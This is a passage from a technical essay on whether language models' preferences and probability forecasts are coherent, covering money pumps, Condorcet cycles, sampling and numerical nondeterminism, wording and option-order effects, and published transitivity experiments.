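| C, B, A | 0.2 | no | no | yes |
| Total for "yes" | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With greedy decoding, the model always chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. A trader who makes each offer in a separate conversation can therefore use it as a money pump. (At one point Goldstein's text gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2 for A against B, but his table implies 0.6 and 0.4.)

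This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with greedy decoding in place of majority rule. *The Value of Research Based on Simple Assumptions about Voters' Preferences* (Gehrlein and Lepelley, 2010) reproduces an example with 60 voters that Condorcet published in 1785. In it, 23 voters rank the candidates ABC, 17 rank them BCA, 10 CAB, 8 CBA and 2 BAC. A beats B by 33 votes to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25. Condorcet thought that a candidate who beats all others in direct comparisons should win the election, but this example has no such candidate.

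For preferences, semantic coherence is the same assumption as the mixture of orderings. It therefore excludes some cycles, such as the earlier one in which a transformer makes each choice with a probability of 73%, and experimenters can test it on real models.

### Does uncertainty guarantee a cycle?

Goldstein's abstract describes intransitive preferences as "guaranteed", but the argument in the body of the paper requires the model to spread its probability over "enough" orderings. The strength of the claim matters to him partly because he suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources from a hostile AI system, which would work only if the system's preferences were reliably cyclic.

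Next-token prediction does not make incoherent choices unavoidable, because many uncertain models have no cycle under greedy decoding. One is the earlier Bradley–Terry example, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C. Its choice probabilities fit a mixture of orderings, so the model is semantically coherent. It is also quite uncertain, as its most likely ordering, ABC, has a probability of only 49%. But greedy decoding always picks the option with the higher score, so it never produces a cycle.

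This example also bears on the claim that token probabilities can't serve as expected values. If the logits of the labels equal the expected values of the options, greedy decoding picks the option with the highest expected value. Goldstein mentions such agents, whose odds of choosing an option grow exponentially with its value, but leaves them for future research. He is right that probability and value behave differently for some options. If A and B are incompatible, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities, whereas its expected value lies between the expected values of A and B. This is a problem if a menu includes "A or B" as an option and the token probabilities must also be the probabilities that statements are true. It doesn't arise in a choice between two separate actions.

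A second family of counterexamples is noise around one central ranking. In a Mallows distribution, each pair of options that an ordering ranks differently from the central ranking multiplies its probability by the same factor below 1. With ABC as the center and a factor of one half, the probabilities are:

- ABC: 38%
- BAC and ACB: 19% each
- BCA and CAB: 9.5% each
- CBA: 4.8%

The top ordering has about the same probability as in Goldstein's table, and the remaining probability is spread over five orderings instead of three. But A beats B with a probability of 67%, B beats C with 67%, and A beats C with 76%, so greedy decoding follows the central ranking. This holds for any number of options. If the central ranking puts A above B, then swapping the two in any ordering that puts B above A gives an ordering that disagrees with the central ranking on fewer pairs and is therefore more probable.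 Each ordering that favors B thus has a more probable partner that favors A, so A is more likely to be preferred to B.

Goldstein's table produces a cycle because it gives no probability to BAC and ACB, the orderings closest to ABC, and gives 0.4 to BCA and CAB, which move ABC's first option to the end or its last option to the front. A model would have such preferences if, for example, its training text came from groups of people who disagree in this particular way, but disagreement alone does not guarantee a cycle.

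We can also ask how common cycles would be if every distribution over the six orderings were equally likely. Embar and Zeilberger, in *Counting Condorcet*, count the possible results of an election with three candidates, where a result is the number of voters who hold each ordering. Three voters can produce 56 results, of which two are cyclic. For 2n − 1 voters, the share of cyclic results is

$$\frac{2\binom{n+3}{5}}{\binom{2n+4}{5}}$$

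As n grows, the numerator approaches 2n⁵/120 and the denominator 32n⁵/120, so the share approaches 1/16. Gehrlein and Lepelley explain that treating all results as equally likely amounts to drawing the probabilities of the six orderings uniformly at random. About 1 in 16 distributions drawn this way therefore leads to a greedy cycle.

No one claims that real preferences follow such a draw. Gehrlein and Lepelley expect the assumption to exaggerate how often cycles occur, because it favors no option over any other. But a trader doesn't need a cycle in every set of three options. If the sets resembled independent uniform draws, 100 of them would contain about six cycles, and the trader could look for those.

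Goldstein concedes part of this later in his paper, writing that much depends on whether a model's uncertainty is confined to orderings that largely agree. Experiments so far also suggest that incoherent choices are not inevitable. The ten Llama models tested in *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* generally satisfied transitivity, though some of the chat-trained versions did not.

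### What changes with sampling

Goldstein argues that if the model samples its answers, two orderings with nonzero probability are enough to make a cycle possible. The model can follow one ordering when choosing between A and B and between B and C, and the other when choosing between A and C.

Switching between two orderings cannot produce a cycle if they differ only by swapping neighbors. Suppose a model follows ABC half of the time and BAC the other half. Both orderings put C last, so the model always chooses A over C and B over C. Only its choice between A and B varies, and neither answer completes a cycle. With two orderings, a cycle is possible only if they disagree about a pair of options and one ordering puts a third option between them. ABC and BCA meet this condition because they disagree about A and C, and ABC puts B between them.

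A trader can still exploit the model that switches between ABC and BAC by repeatedly offering it whichever of A and B it does not hold, for a fee of 1. The model accepts half of the offers, so it loses 0.5 per offer on average, and its refusals cost the trader nothing. Strictly speaking, this isn't intransitivity, since only two options are involved.

The more uncertain the model is, the faster it loses money. If it chooses A over B with a probability of 99.9%, the trader needs about 1,000 offers to get it to give up A and about one more to sell A back, so he earns two fees in about 1,001 offers. Every sampled model is exploitable in this sense because the softmax never gives a label a probability of exactly zero, but the loss is negligible if the model is confident enough.

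Goldstein's claim that sampling makes the situation even worse than greedy decoding is only partly right. Sampling exposes more models to exploitation, but it makes the cycle in his own example less reliable. The model's three choices in that example always form a cycle under greedy decoding, but do so only 28% of the time under sampling (0.6³ = 21.6% in one direction plus 0.4³ = 6.4% in the other). By contrast, the Mallows distribution with a factor of one half never cycles under greedy decoding but does so 19% of the time under sampling.

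### Could training produce coherent answers?

Goldstein considers the objection that a model could have what he calls deviant token probabilities, either by giving up semantic coherence or by being almost certain of each answer. He argues that training works against both.

A model could usefully give up semantic coherence by treating some questions as primary and deriving its answers to others from them. In the race, it would first assign 0.4 to "yes" for A and for B. Greedy decoding then answers "no" to both, so the model would assign at least 0.51 to "no" when a user asks about "A or B", although the propositions call for 0.2. For preferences, it could derive the choice between A and C from the other two choices. He leaves open whether this can work for a whole language. Treating simple sentences as primary and compound ones as secondary isn't enough, because if exactly one of A, B and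 C must be true, answering "no" to A and B commits the model to "yes" for C, which is also a simple sentence.

His main objection is that such a model predicts text badly. He reasons that if 40% of the answers in the training text accept A and 40% accept B, then many must accept "A or B". Suppose 80% do. The standard training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. When asked about "A or B", a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, matching its true frequency, has an average loss of 0.50, while one that gives it 0.49 has an average loss of 0.71. Training would push the second model back toward semantic coherence.

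This reasoning assumes that the frequencies of answers in text are semantically coherent, but they need not be. If every writer believes that each horse has a 40% chance and states her best guess, all of them write "no" for A, "no" for B and "yes" for A or B. The best predictor of their text gives those answers a probability of 1. If every writer instead averages the three hypotheses about the chances, the best predictor gives a probability of 1 to the answers 21%, 25% and 46%, which no bookmaker can exploit. Next-token training rewards a model for matching what people write, so the coherence of its answers depends on the coherence of theirs. Those answers may also be incoherent because different people answer different questions and disagree with each other.

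There is also a question about which kind of coherence matters. A person who delegates purchases to a model deals with its outputs, so it would be odd for her to prefer orderly token probabilities to orderly choices. Goldstein answers that someone who gives up semantic coherence needs another explanation of why the reversal curse is irrational, but he grants that the strange outputs the curse causes might provide one. For preferences, the dilemma doesn't always arise, since the Bradley–Terry and Mallows examples have both semantically coherent probabilities and transitive greedy choices.

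The other way a model could avoid incoherent choices is to weigh the three hypotheses in its earlier layers and give "21%" almost all of the probability at the end. Goldstein replies that developers add a regularization term to the training loss that penalizes extreme predictions, and that text about chances and preferences is varied, so intermediate probabilities predict it best.

The regularization argument is weak. Some regularizers do penalize confident predictions, but weight decay, a common regularizer, penalizes large weights and still allows confident predictions where the data support them. Trained models do produce extreme probabilities. In the experiments of Wasson and colleagues, the two permitted labels together received almost all of the probability. Greedy choices are also coherent whenever one ordering has a probability above 0.5, so a regularizer that kept every probability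 below 0.9 would not prevent transitive choices.

Consistency is harder to achieve when choices are sampled. If the ordering ABC has a probability of 95% and the other five orderings have 1% each, independently sampled choices for the three pairs still form a cycle about 3% of the time.

The argument from varied text is stronger, but it applies mainly to pretraining. Goldstein notes that developers also train models to give answers that people prefer, and considers this irrelevant to his case. But he expects intermediate probabilities because they predict text accurately, and reinforcement learning rewards something else. If one answer earns the highest reward, a model that maximizes reward always gives it. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, which preserves some of the spread in probabilities. Experiments on forecasts provide some evidence of how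 concentrated the answers of finished models are.

### Dutch books against real forecasts

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested whether models' forecasts obey the rules of probability. They took questions about future events from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, generated others from news articles, and used both to build sets of logically related questions. They put each question to the model separately, as Goldstein's argument assumes. They then treated the forecasts as market prices and calculated the guaranteed profit a trader could make from them.

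A set failed if this profit was at least as large as for a forecaster who gives an event 50% and its negation 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, often failed:

| Requirement | Failures, forecasting sites | Failures, news articles |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation sum to 100% | 58% | 52% |
| A reworded question gets the same forecast | 56% | 53% |
| If A implies B, B is at least as probable as A | 27% | 18% |
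| A plus B equals "A or B" plus "A and B" | 65% | 57% |
| A times "B given A" equals "A and B" | 41% | 66% |

The first two rows don't fit Goldstein's account of greedy decoding. If a semantically coherent model's most likely answer for an event is 30%, its most likely answer is also 30% for a reworded version and 70% for the negation. Such a model would always pass these two tests under greedy decoding. So either sampling made the answers vary from question to question, or the model was not semantically coherent.

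The failures are somewhat related to accuracy. For the rule about conditional probabilities in the last row, Paleka and colleagues found that models with larger violations also made less accurate forecasts, with correlations of 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, respectively. They attribute part of the pattern to better models being both more consistent and more accurate. Consistency doesn't imply accuracy, since a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the negation and rewording tests.

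They also built a program that asks GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusts its forecast to remove the trader's profit. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules the program used, but didn't reliably make them more accurate or more consistent on other rules. Even on a rule the program used, some inconsistency remains. Suppose a question gets 50%, a rewording of it gets 60%, and a rewording of that gets 70%. Adjusting each forecast toward the next gives about 55% and 65% for the first two, which still differ.

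Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, repeated the exercise with 15 more recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They showed each model 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges. In separate sessions, they asked for the probability of each of the 14 events made up of one, two or three of these ranges. They then computed the largest profit per dollar staked that a bookmaker could guarantee from the model's answers. This number also equals the distance from the answers to the nearest coherent set of probabilities, measured by the largest gap on any one answer. If it is 0.01, some coherent set is within one percentage point of every answer, and no coherent set is closer.

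In one of their examples, a model gave a 40% probability to a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 38.33% to one between 0 and 1, and 81.67% to one between −1 and 1. A bookmaker who buys the two narrow bets from the model and sells it the wide one gains 3.34 cents on three one-dollar bets, or about 1.1 cents per dollar staked. This is the same kind of Dutch book as Goldstein's, with the trades reversed. Goldstein's bookmaker gains 40 dollars on three 100-dollar bets, or about 13 cents per dollar.

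All 15 models were incoherent, but the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Mistral was therefore more exploitable on average than Goldstein's imaginary model, although a bookmaker has more opportunities with 14 events than with three. Accuracy varied much less, but more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

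To examine how much of the incoherence comes from randomness, Andrews and Sarkar also asked GPT-OSS-120B each question five times, at a temperature of 1 and with forecasts to four decimal places. In 95% of cases, all five answers were identical. A model that gave its most likely forecast a probability of only 0.5 would repeat it in all five answers about 3% of the time, so this model must usually have given one forecast a probability close to 1. Averaging the five answers, the remedy that works in Goldstein's example, reduced the guaranteed profit only modestly.

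Both parts of his account fail for this model. Its answers are not spread over competing hypotheses, yet they are incoherent. If it had been semantically coherent and nearly certain, its forecasts would have added up. These results cover one model and one kind of question, and the model could reason before it answered, so we can infer little from them about how a model that answers at once spreads its probabilities.

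The prompt mattered more than the randomness. When Andrews and Sarkar gave GPT-OSS-120B the share of past returns in each range, its forecasts became more coherent. When they told it to count the returns itself and start from those shares, the forecasts became much less coherent. A user's remark that "my gut says the probability is around 70%" and an optimistic comment about the stock each made them less coherent. Questions that linked two stocks or several days also raised the guaranteed profit, even when the number of questions stayed the same.

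Experiments have exploited language models' choices as well as their forecasts. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites experiments that extracted money from models with Dutch books and with money pumps.

The incoherence nearly disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions in a single prompt. The remaining guaranteed profit was about what rounding alone would produce. This result is consistent with Goldstein's argument, which concerns questions asked in separate conversations. He sees no barrier in principle to coherent answers when a model can read its earlier ones.

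## How do sampling, wording and earlier tokens produce inconsistent choices?

### Cycles from random draws

A model that ranks A above B and B above C can still answer in a cycle, because sampling makes each answer a random draw. If an experimenter asks about the three pairs in separate conversations, the draws are independent. A cycle can run in either of two directions, so its probability is

$$P(\text{cycle}) = p_{AB}\,p_{BC}\,p_{CA} + p_{BA}\,p_{CB}\,p_{AC}$$

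where p with the subscript AB is the probability of choosing A over B, and so on. Suppose a model follows Bradley–Terry scores under which A beats B in 70% of draws, and B beats C in 70%. The odds are 7 to 3 in both cases. They multiply to 49 to 9 for A over C, so A beats C in 84.5% of draws. The probability of a cycle is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.155 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.845, or about 15%, although the scores are perfectly transitive.

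Each direction of the cycle contributes 7.6%. The two directions are equally likely under any Bradley–Terry scores because the odds around the cycle multiply to one. If a model cycles much more often in one direction than the other, this kind of noise can't be the only cause.

Lowering the temperature makes these cycles rarer. Their probability falls to about 5% at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.2% at 0.25. At a temperature of 2 it is 22%, and it approaches 25% as the choices become coin flips. With more options, some cycles are almost certain. If ten options have evenly spaced scores and each beats the next in 70% of draws, drawing once for every pair makes about four of the 120 triples cyclic on average. A count of cycles is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of how many the noise alone would produce.

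Greedy decoding removes this noise, and majority voting removes most of it. If the experimenter asks about each pair 11 times and takes the majority answer, the 15% falls to about 1%. Neither method reduces cycles between prompts. In the earlier three-prompt example, the model's sampled answers form a cycle 41% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 69% at 0.5. Lowering the temperature is therefore a simple way to distinguish the two kinds of cycle, because cycles from sampling disappear while cycles between prompts become more frequent.

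Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which of two closely matched answers to a question was better. Each model judged 29 such pairs 50 times each at a temperature of 1, and could also declare a tie. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict on that question. The medians were only 4% and 6%, and on about three in ten questions all 50 verdicts were the same, but on one question 56% of verdicts differed from the most common one. At temperature 0, the averages fell to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so some of these differences may be order effects.

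Other experiments have found less randomness. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), models gave the same answer in all 33 draws for 82.7% of model-question pairs. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a model's ratings of sentences containing "only" or "even" hardly changed between temperatures of 0 and 2. The softmax formula predicts this if the logit gaps are large, so sampling mostly matters where a model is close to indifferent. For example, if one label's logit is 10 higher than another's, the weaker label gets 0.005% of their joint probability at a temperature of 1 and 0.7% at a temperature of 2.

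### Why temperature 0 is not fully repeatable

Greedy decoding often gives different outputs for the same input, even though it involves no random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) traces the problem to the way computers add numbers. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so it rounds, and the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because rounding drops the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

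A server processes several users' requests together, in a batch, and its software chooses a different order of addition for different batch sizes. The logits for one user's prompt therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the server at that moment. The user can't see or control this, so the variation looks random to her. Many people had blamed the parallel processors inside a graphics chip, which may finish in a different order each time, but He argues that they are not the main cause, because a model's forward pass normally adds numbers in a fixed order for a given batch size.

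He requested 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from a large Qwen model at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". With replacement software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, the replacement took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26.

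Such small errors can reverse a greedy choice only if the top two tokens are almost tied. Their effect on sampling depends on how much they change the probabilities. If a token has probability P at a temperature of 1, a small change in its logit changes P by about P(1 − P) times as much. An error of 0.1 in the logit raises a probability of 50% to 52.5%, but raises 99% only to 99.1%. This is consistent with *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which measured significant variation for token probabilities between 20% and 80% and almost none near 0% or 100%.

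A single forced choice is therefore fairly stable unless the model is nearly indifferent. Long reasoning is less stable, because a near-tie at any of its many tokens can change the rest of the text. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on competition math problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 setups. For the two models that don't reason at length, it was below 2 points. With a 32-bit format, the variation almost vanished. In one case where two runs diverged, the token "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in the first run, but "know" was a hundredth of a percentage point less likely than "have" in the second.

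Developers have since added deterministic modes to vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for deterministic output can cut a server's speed by 56% for everyone in the batch, and suggests that this may be why people use such modes mainly for debugging. *Vosti* (2026) shows that both programs' deterministic modes still produce different logits for the same prompt when the server varies other things, such as how it splits a long prompt into pieces or whether it reuses stored results.

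### When reasoning comes before the choice

If a model writes out its reasoning first, sampling affects the choice mainly through the reasoning. The probability of answering A is an average over all the reasoning traces r that the model might write after the prompt x:

$$P(A \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(A \mid x, r)$$

Each P(A | x, r) comes from a single softmax and obeys Luce's rule. The average generally does not. Suppose a model chooses among three products and is equally likely to reason about price or about quality:

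| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After reasoning about price | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| After reasoning about quality | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Average | 45% | 15% | 40% |

The odds of A against B are 3 to 1. Suppose the program blocks the label "C" at the final token and changes nothing else. In a single softmax, the odds would stay at 3 to 1. Here, A's probability becomes 89% after reasoning about price and 33% after reasoning about quality, which averages to 61%, so the odds fall to about 1.6 to 1. They fall because blocking C frees a lot of probability in the trace about quality, and two-thirds of it goes to B.

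Temperature also works differently when a model reasons before answering. Suppose half of the reasoning traces lead to a 99% probability of A and the other half to a 99% probability of B. Lowering the temperature for the final token alone makes each answer more certain but leaves the overall split at 50–50, because the randomness is in the trace. An experimenter who reads the label probabilities after one trace would see a near-certain answer and miss that another trace leads to the opposite one. However, GPT-OSS-120B could reason before its forecasts and still almost always repeated them exactly, so reasoning doesn't always make a model's answers vary.

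An average over reasoning traces resembles the mixture of orderings. The model that Chawla and colleagues fitted to choice data has the same form, in which a random draw picks one of several sets of scores and those scores determine the choice. But a language model writes its trace after reading the options, so the trace can depend on the question. The language model might therefore reason like the academic with his three contracts and choose in a cycle with near certainty, which no mixture of orderings can do.

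Whether the three choices share a reasoning trace also affects how often they form a cycle. Suppose a model's reasoning leads it to the ranking ABC, BCA or CAB with equal probability, whichever pair it is asked about. If it makes each choice in a separate conversation, it reasons afresh each time, and its choices form a cycle with probability (2/3)³ + (1/3)³, or one-third. If it reasons once and makes all three choices from the same ranking, they never form a cycle.

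### Rewording

Rewording a question changes the context and therefore the logits, and nothing in the architecture keeps the answer the same. Sclar and colleagues (2023) and Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2024) were early to show how much a prompt's format and the order of its answer options can matter. More recent studies separate the effect of rewording from that of repetition. This is essential because a model whose answers vary when the same question is repeated will also vary when the question is reworded.

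*Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (Lee, 2026) tested eight models at temperature 0 on conflicts between two values, such as security and self-direction. When Lee repeated some prompts three to four weeks later, between 91.7% and 98.6% of each model's choices stayed the same. Each conflict came in five variants that had the same values, field, severity and time pressure. Models made the same choice in all five variants in only 57.4% to 69.2% of cases.

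These figures exaggerate the difference, because five answers would all agree less often than two by chance alone. If every conflict were equally stable, the five-way figures would imply that any two variants agree about 81% to 87% of the time, which is still clearly below the agreement between repeats. The variants also differed in more than wording. Lee prompted each model to invent a concrete dilemma that fit the conditions, so a model could change its choice because the story had changed, which may be reasonable.

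Yagubyan tested ten of the questions with a second set of judging instructions that had the same meaning. The majority verdict changed in five of the 20 combinations of question and model (25%). With 20 trials per combination and closely matched answers, chance could account for some of these changes. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compared repeats of the same prompt with altered prompts at temperature 0. The share of distinct outputs rose from 0.24 to 0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.09 to 0.27 for a small Llama model. But this measure counts any difference in the text, so two outputs that recommend the same thing in different words count as inconsistent.

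Framing is a form of rewording that pushes answers in a particular direction. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes experiments with math problems that compare two quantities. Logically equivalent versions contained the word "more", "less" or "equal", and models' answers shifted toward whichever word the question used. This is an error because the problems had correct answers.

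### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers score answers. A common method compares the probabilities of a few permitted answers at a fixed point in the text. If a reworded prompt leads the model to write "The correct option is B", a scoring program that accepts only the letter may mark a correct answer as wrong.

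They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. Under the usual scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether each answer matched the correct one, the standard deviation was half a point. (They also give a range of 17 points under this second method, which must be a slip, since 12 values with such a range have a standard deviation of at least 3 points.)

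This is good evidence that older studies overstated how much wording affects accuracy, but weaker evidence about preferences, because average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. Human annotators found such changes in a sample of 50 questions per benchmark. Under all 12 templates, 86% of the school science questions got the same mark, right or wrong, compared with only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a much harder set. Answers may have changed more often than these figures show, since two different wrong answers count as the same mark. A choice between closely valued options, with no correct answer, is probably more like the hard questions than the easy ones.

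For the artefact to occur, the model must also answer in a form that the scoring misses. In the experiments of Wasson and colleagues, the permitted labels had almost all of the probability, so the scoring could miss little. Any study that reads label probabilities can report the total for the permitted labels, and a low total is a reason to be more suspicious of apparent sensitivity to wording.

### Option order and labels

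When an experimenter swaps two options, the model may respond to the position of an option or to the label attached to it. A simple extension of Bradley–Terry adds a constant b for being listed first. *DIAL* (2026) uses this model to correct the verdicts of language models that judge answers, with a separate b for each judge:

$$\log\frac{P(i)}{P(j)} = s_i - s_j \pm b$$

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores of the two options, and the sign is plus if i comes first and minus if j does. Two measurements are enough to separate the preference from the order effect. Suppose a model chooses i in 80% of draws when i is first and in 40% when j is first. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41. Half their sum, 0.49, is the gap between the scores, and half their difference, 0.90, is the order effect b. Without the order effect, the model would choose i 62% of the time.

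The more probable answer changes with the order exactly when b is larger than the gap between the scores. This explains why, as the survey on reward modeling reports, position matters most when the options are close in quality. It also explains why measurements differ so much between tasks. *Maya a1* (2026) rotated the three to five options in some easy classification tasks. A Gemma model, which was right at least 96% of the time in these tasks, changed its answer on 0% to 2.4% of items. By contrast, presentation order changed 87% of the rankings that Wasson and colleagues compared in their moral dilemmas. Buchanan and Foster also found that two labels for the same portfolio could get different probabilities.

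An order effect can hide cycles as well as create them. Suppose a model always picks the option listed first and has no preference among the options themselves. If the experimenter asks "A or B?", "B or C?" and "A or C?", the model's choices follow the ranking A, B, C and pass any test of transitivity. If the third question is "C or A?" instead, the choices form a cycle. If the experimenter asks each question in both orders, the model picks each option half the time, which correctly suggests indifference.

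The effect varies in size by model and format, and it is often small. In a task described in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most models chose each position in a list almost equally often, and people favored early positions far more than most of the models did. In Yagubyan's experiment, GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict favored the answer shown first on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini's did so on 17, which could easily be due to chance.

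Most order effects in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* were also small, with GPT-5-mini as the exception. It favored the first option by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its answer freely, but favored the last option by 12.9 points in a forced choice and by 23.3 points in yes-or-no questions. No single value of b describes such a model, so a correction estimated in one format can increase the bias in another.

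*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models up to 160 candidates to choose from and found that most models, especially the smaller ones, concentrated their choices on the early candidates. It reversed the numbering while leaving the candidates in place to test whether the models preferred early positions or low numbers. They mostly preferred early positions. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* likewise found that it made no difference which letter stood for which verdict.

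### What each token can draw on

Causal masking can make decoder-only transformers treat the first and second options differently, because it lets each token draw only on earlier ones. Suppose the prompt offers "a sure payment of 5" and then "an even chance of 0 or 12". The network processes the sure payment without any information about the gamble, so its internal numbers for those tokens are the same whatever the alternative is. When it processes the gamble, it can already compare it with the 5. Swapping the options reverses these roles and so changes the computation for both.

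The model answers from the final token, which can draw on both options. Training can therefore produce weights that compensate for the difference in how the options are encoded, and the low rates for the Gemma model in *Maya a1* suggest that it largely does so in easy tasks. But the architecture does not guarantee this robustness. Repeating the pair in the prompt would let the network process a second copy of each option after both have appeared, though it would still encode them at different positions.

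Order effects also occur in models without causal masking. *Maya a1* compares the Gemma model with Laya, an encoder, a type of network that normally lets every token draw on every other and doesn't write text token by token. On a task with five classes of hardware, rotating the options changed Laya's answer on 31.7% of items and Gemma's on 2.4%. A later version of Laya with a redesigned layout of the options changed no answers on that task, but it still changed one answer on each of two other tasks.

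A model's own output creates a similar dependency. If a model answers before giving its reasons, the written reasons cannot have influenced the answer, which was already in the context. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 70% and "B" 30%, and the program draws "B". The model then writes a justification that follows from "B", which may be as fluent as the one it would have written for "A". A user who reads only this conversation cannot tell that the model would usually have chosen "A". Lee's answer format lists a summary, then the choice, then the reasoning, so a model that fills in the fields in order chooses before it explains.

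The answer also stays in the context for later questions. This can make later answers more consistent, as with the forecasts that GPT-OSS-120B gave in a single prompt, but it can also let an unlucky sample influence them. Long conversations can cause additional drift.

### The reversal curse

The reversal curse is a dependence on token order that arises during training. When a model trains on the earlier sentence about Valentina Tereshkova, the loss includes a term for predicting the description, the first woman in space, after her name, but no term for predicting her name after the description. If the description fits only one person, then by the laws of probability, its probability after her name determines how likely her name is after the description. But the network computes the two probabilities in different contexts, and nothing in the architecture makes them consistent.

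The reversal curse concerns facts that a model has to recall from its weights. If the fact is stated in the context, the model can work out the answer in either direction. This suggests that a model could learn from training text that A is better than B and still answer inconsistently when asked what is worse than A.

Larger collections of text are more likely to state a well-known fact in both directions, and a model trained on both statements doesn't need to reverse either one. The improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 therefore does not show that larger models have learned to reverse facts. Because next-token pretraining still runs from left to right, the reversal curse is most likely to persist for obscure facts that the training text states in only one direction.

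### Repeat, paraphrase, swap

To find out which cause is responsible for an inconsistent choice, an experimenter can change one thing at a time:

| What changes | What stays the same | What a difference indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeat) | The whole prompt | Sampling, or numerical error at temperature 0 |
| The wording (paraphrase) | Options, order and labels | Sensitivity to wording |
| The order of the options (swap) | Wording, and the label at each position | Position |
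| The labels | Wording and order | Preference for a label |

Repeated draws from the same prompt have to come first, because comparisons between prompts are hard to interpret without them. Suppose a model chooses A in 80% of draws when A is listed first and in 40% when it is second. An experimenter who asks once in each order gets two different choices 56% of the time and might attribute all of this disagreement to the order. But two draws in the same order also differ, 32% of the time with A first and 48% with A second, or 40% on average. Only the remaining 16 percentage points come from the order. In general, if the two probabilities of choosing A are p and q, changing the order adds (p − q)² to the average disagreement rate within the same order. With one draw per condition, an experimenter cannot separate the effect of order from sampling variation.

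Chawla and colleagues' design covers all four rows of the table. They asked seven models to choose between every pair of 50 items, in four wordings and both orders, with random labels and several samples per condition. The models' choices violated strong stochastic transitivity more than any single set of scores with noise could explain. When Chawla and colleagues repeated the test within one wording and one order at a time, the violations were still significant in every case.

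However, holding the order fixed does not remove its influence. If A always comes before B and C, and B before C, the model adds b to the first option's lead in every pair, which alone can violate strong stochastic transitivity. The test on the pooled data is more informative about order. If a model followed fixed scores with the same b in every pair, the average over both orders would depend only on the gap between the two scores, and strong stochastic transitivity would hold. So a constant preference for one position cannot explain the pooled violations, but an order effect that varies from pair to pair could.

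## How transitive are models' choices when tested?

Published results on transitivity seem to conflict but are mostly compatible, because the experiments differed in how they counted failures, which answers they averaged together and which kinds of transitivity they tested. Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in fewer than 1% of triples of options for the largest models. Wasson and colleagues found at least one cycle in 24 of 60 sets of choices, and Chawla and colleagues found violations of strong transitivity in nearly every test they ran.

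### Fewer cycles in more capable models

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak or 10 dollars to a fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. There were 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about, so the researchers started with random pairs and fitted their Thurstone model to the answers. They then repeatedly added pairs of outcomes that had similar estimated utilities and had appeared in few comparisons. They usually asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1.

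The share of triples that formed a cycle was lower for models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Coin flips would produce cycles in 25% of triples, and so would decisive but arbitrary choices, so a rate below 1% is good evidence that the choices mostly follow an order.

The decline is harder to interpret because larger models also chose more decisively. More decisive choices lead to fewer cycles from sampling, as a lower temperature would, even if the underlying ranking stays the same.

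The fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately for larger models. A prediction counted as correct if the model more often chose the option with the higher average utility. This tests only weak transitivity. In a Thurstone model, the option with the higher average utility is always chosen more than half the time, whatever the variances, so the fitted utilities can never predict a cycle.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense. As further evidence, they report that a linear formula can predict a large model's utilities from its internal states. They also asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The utilities are therefore connected to other behavior, but they did not predict many of the answers.

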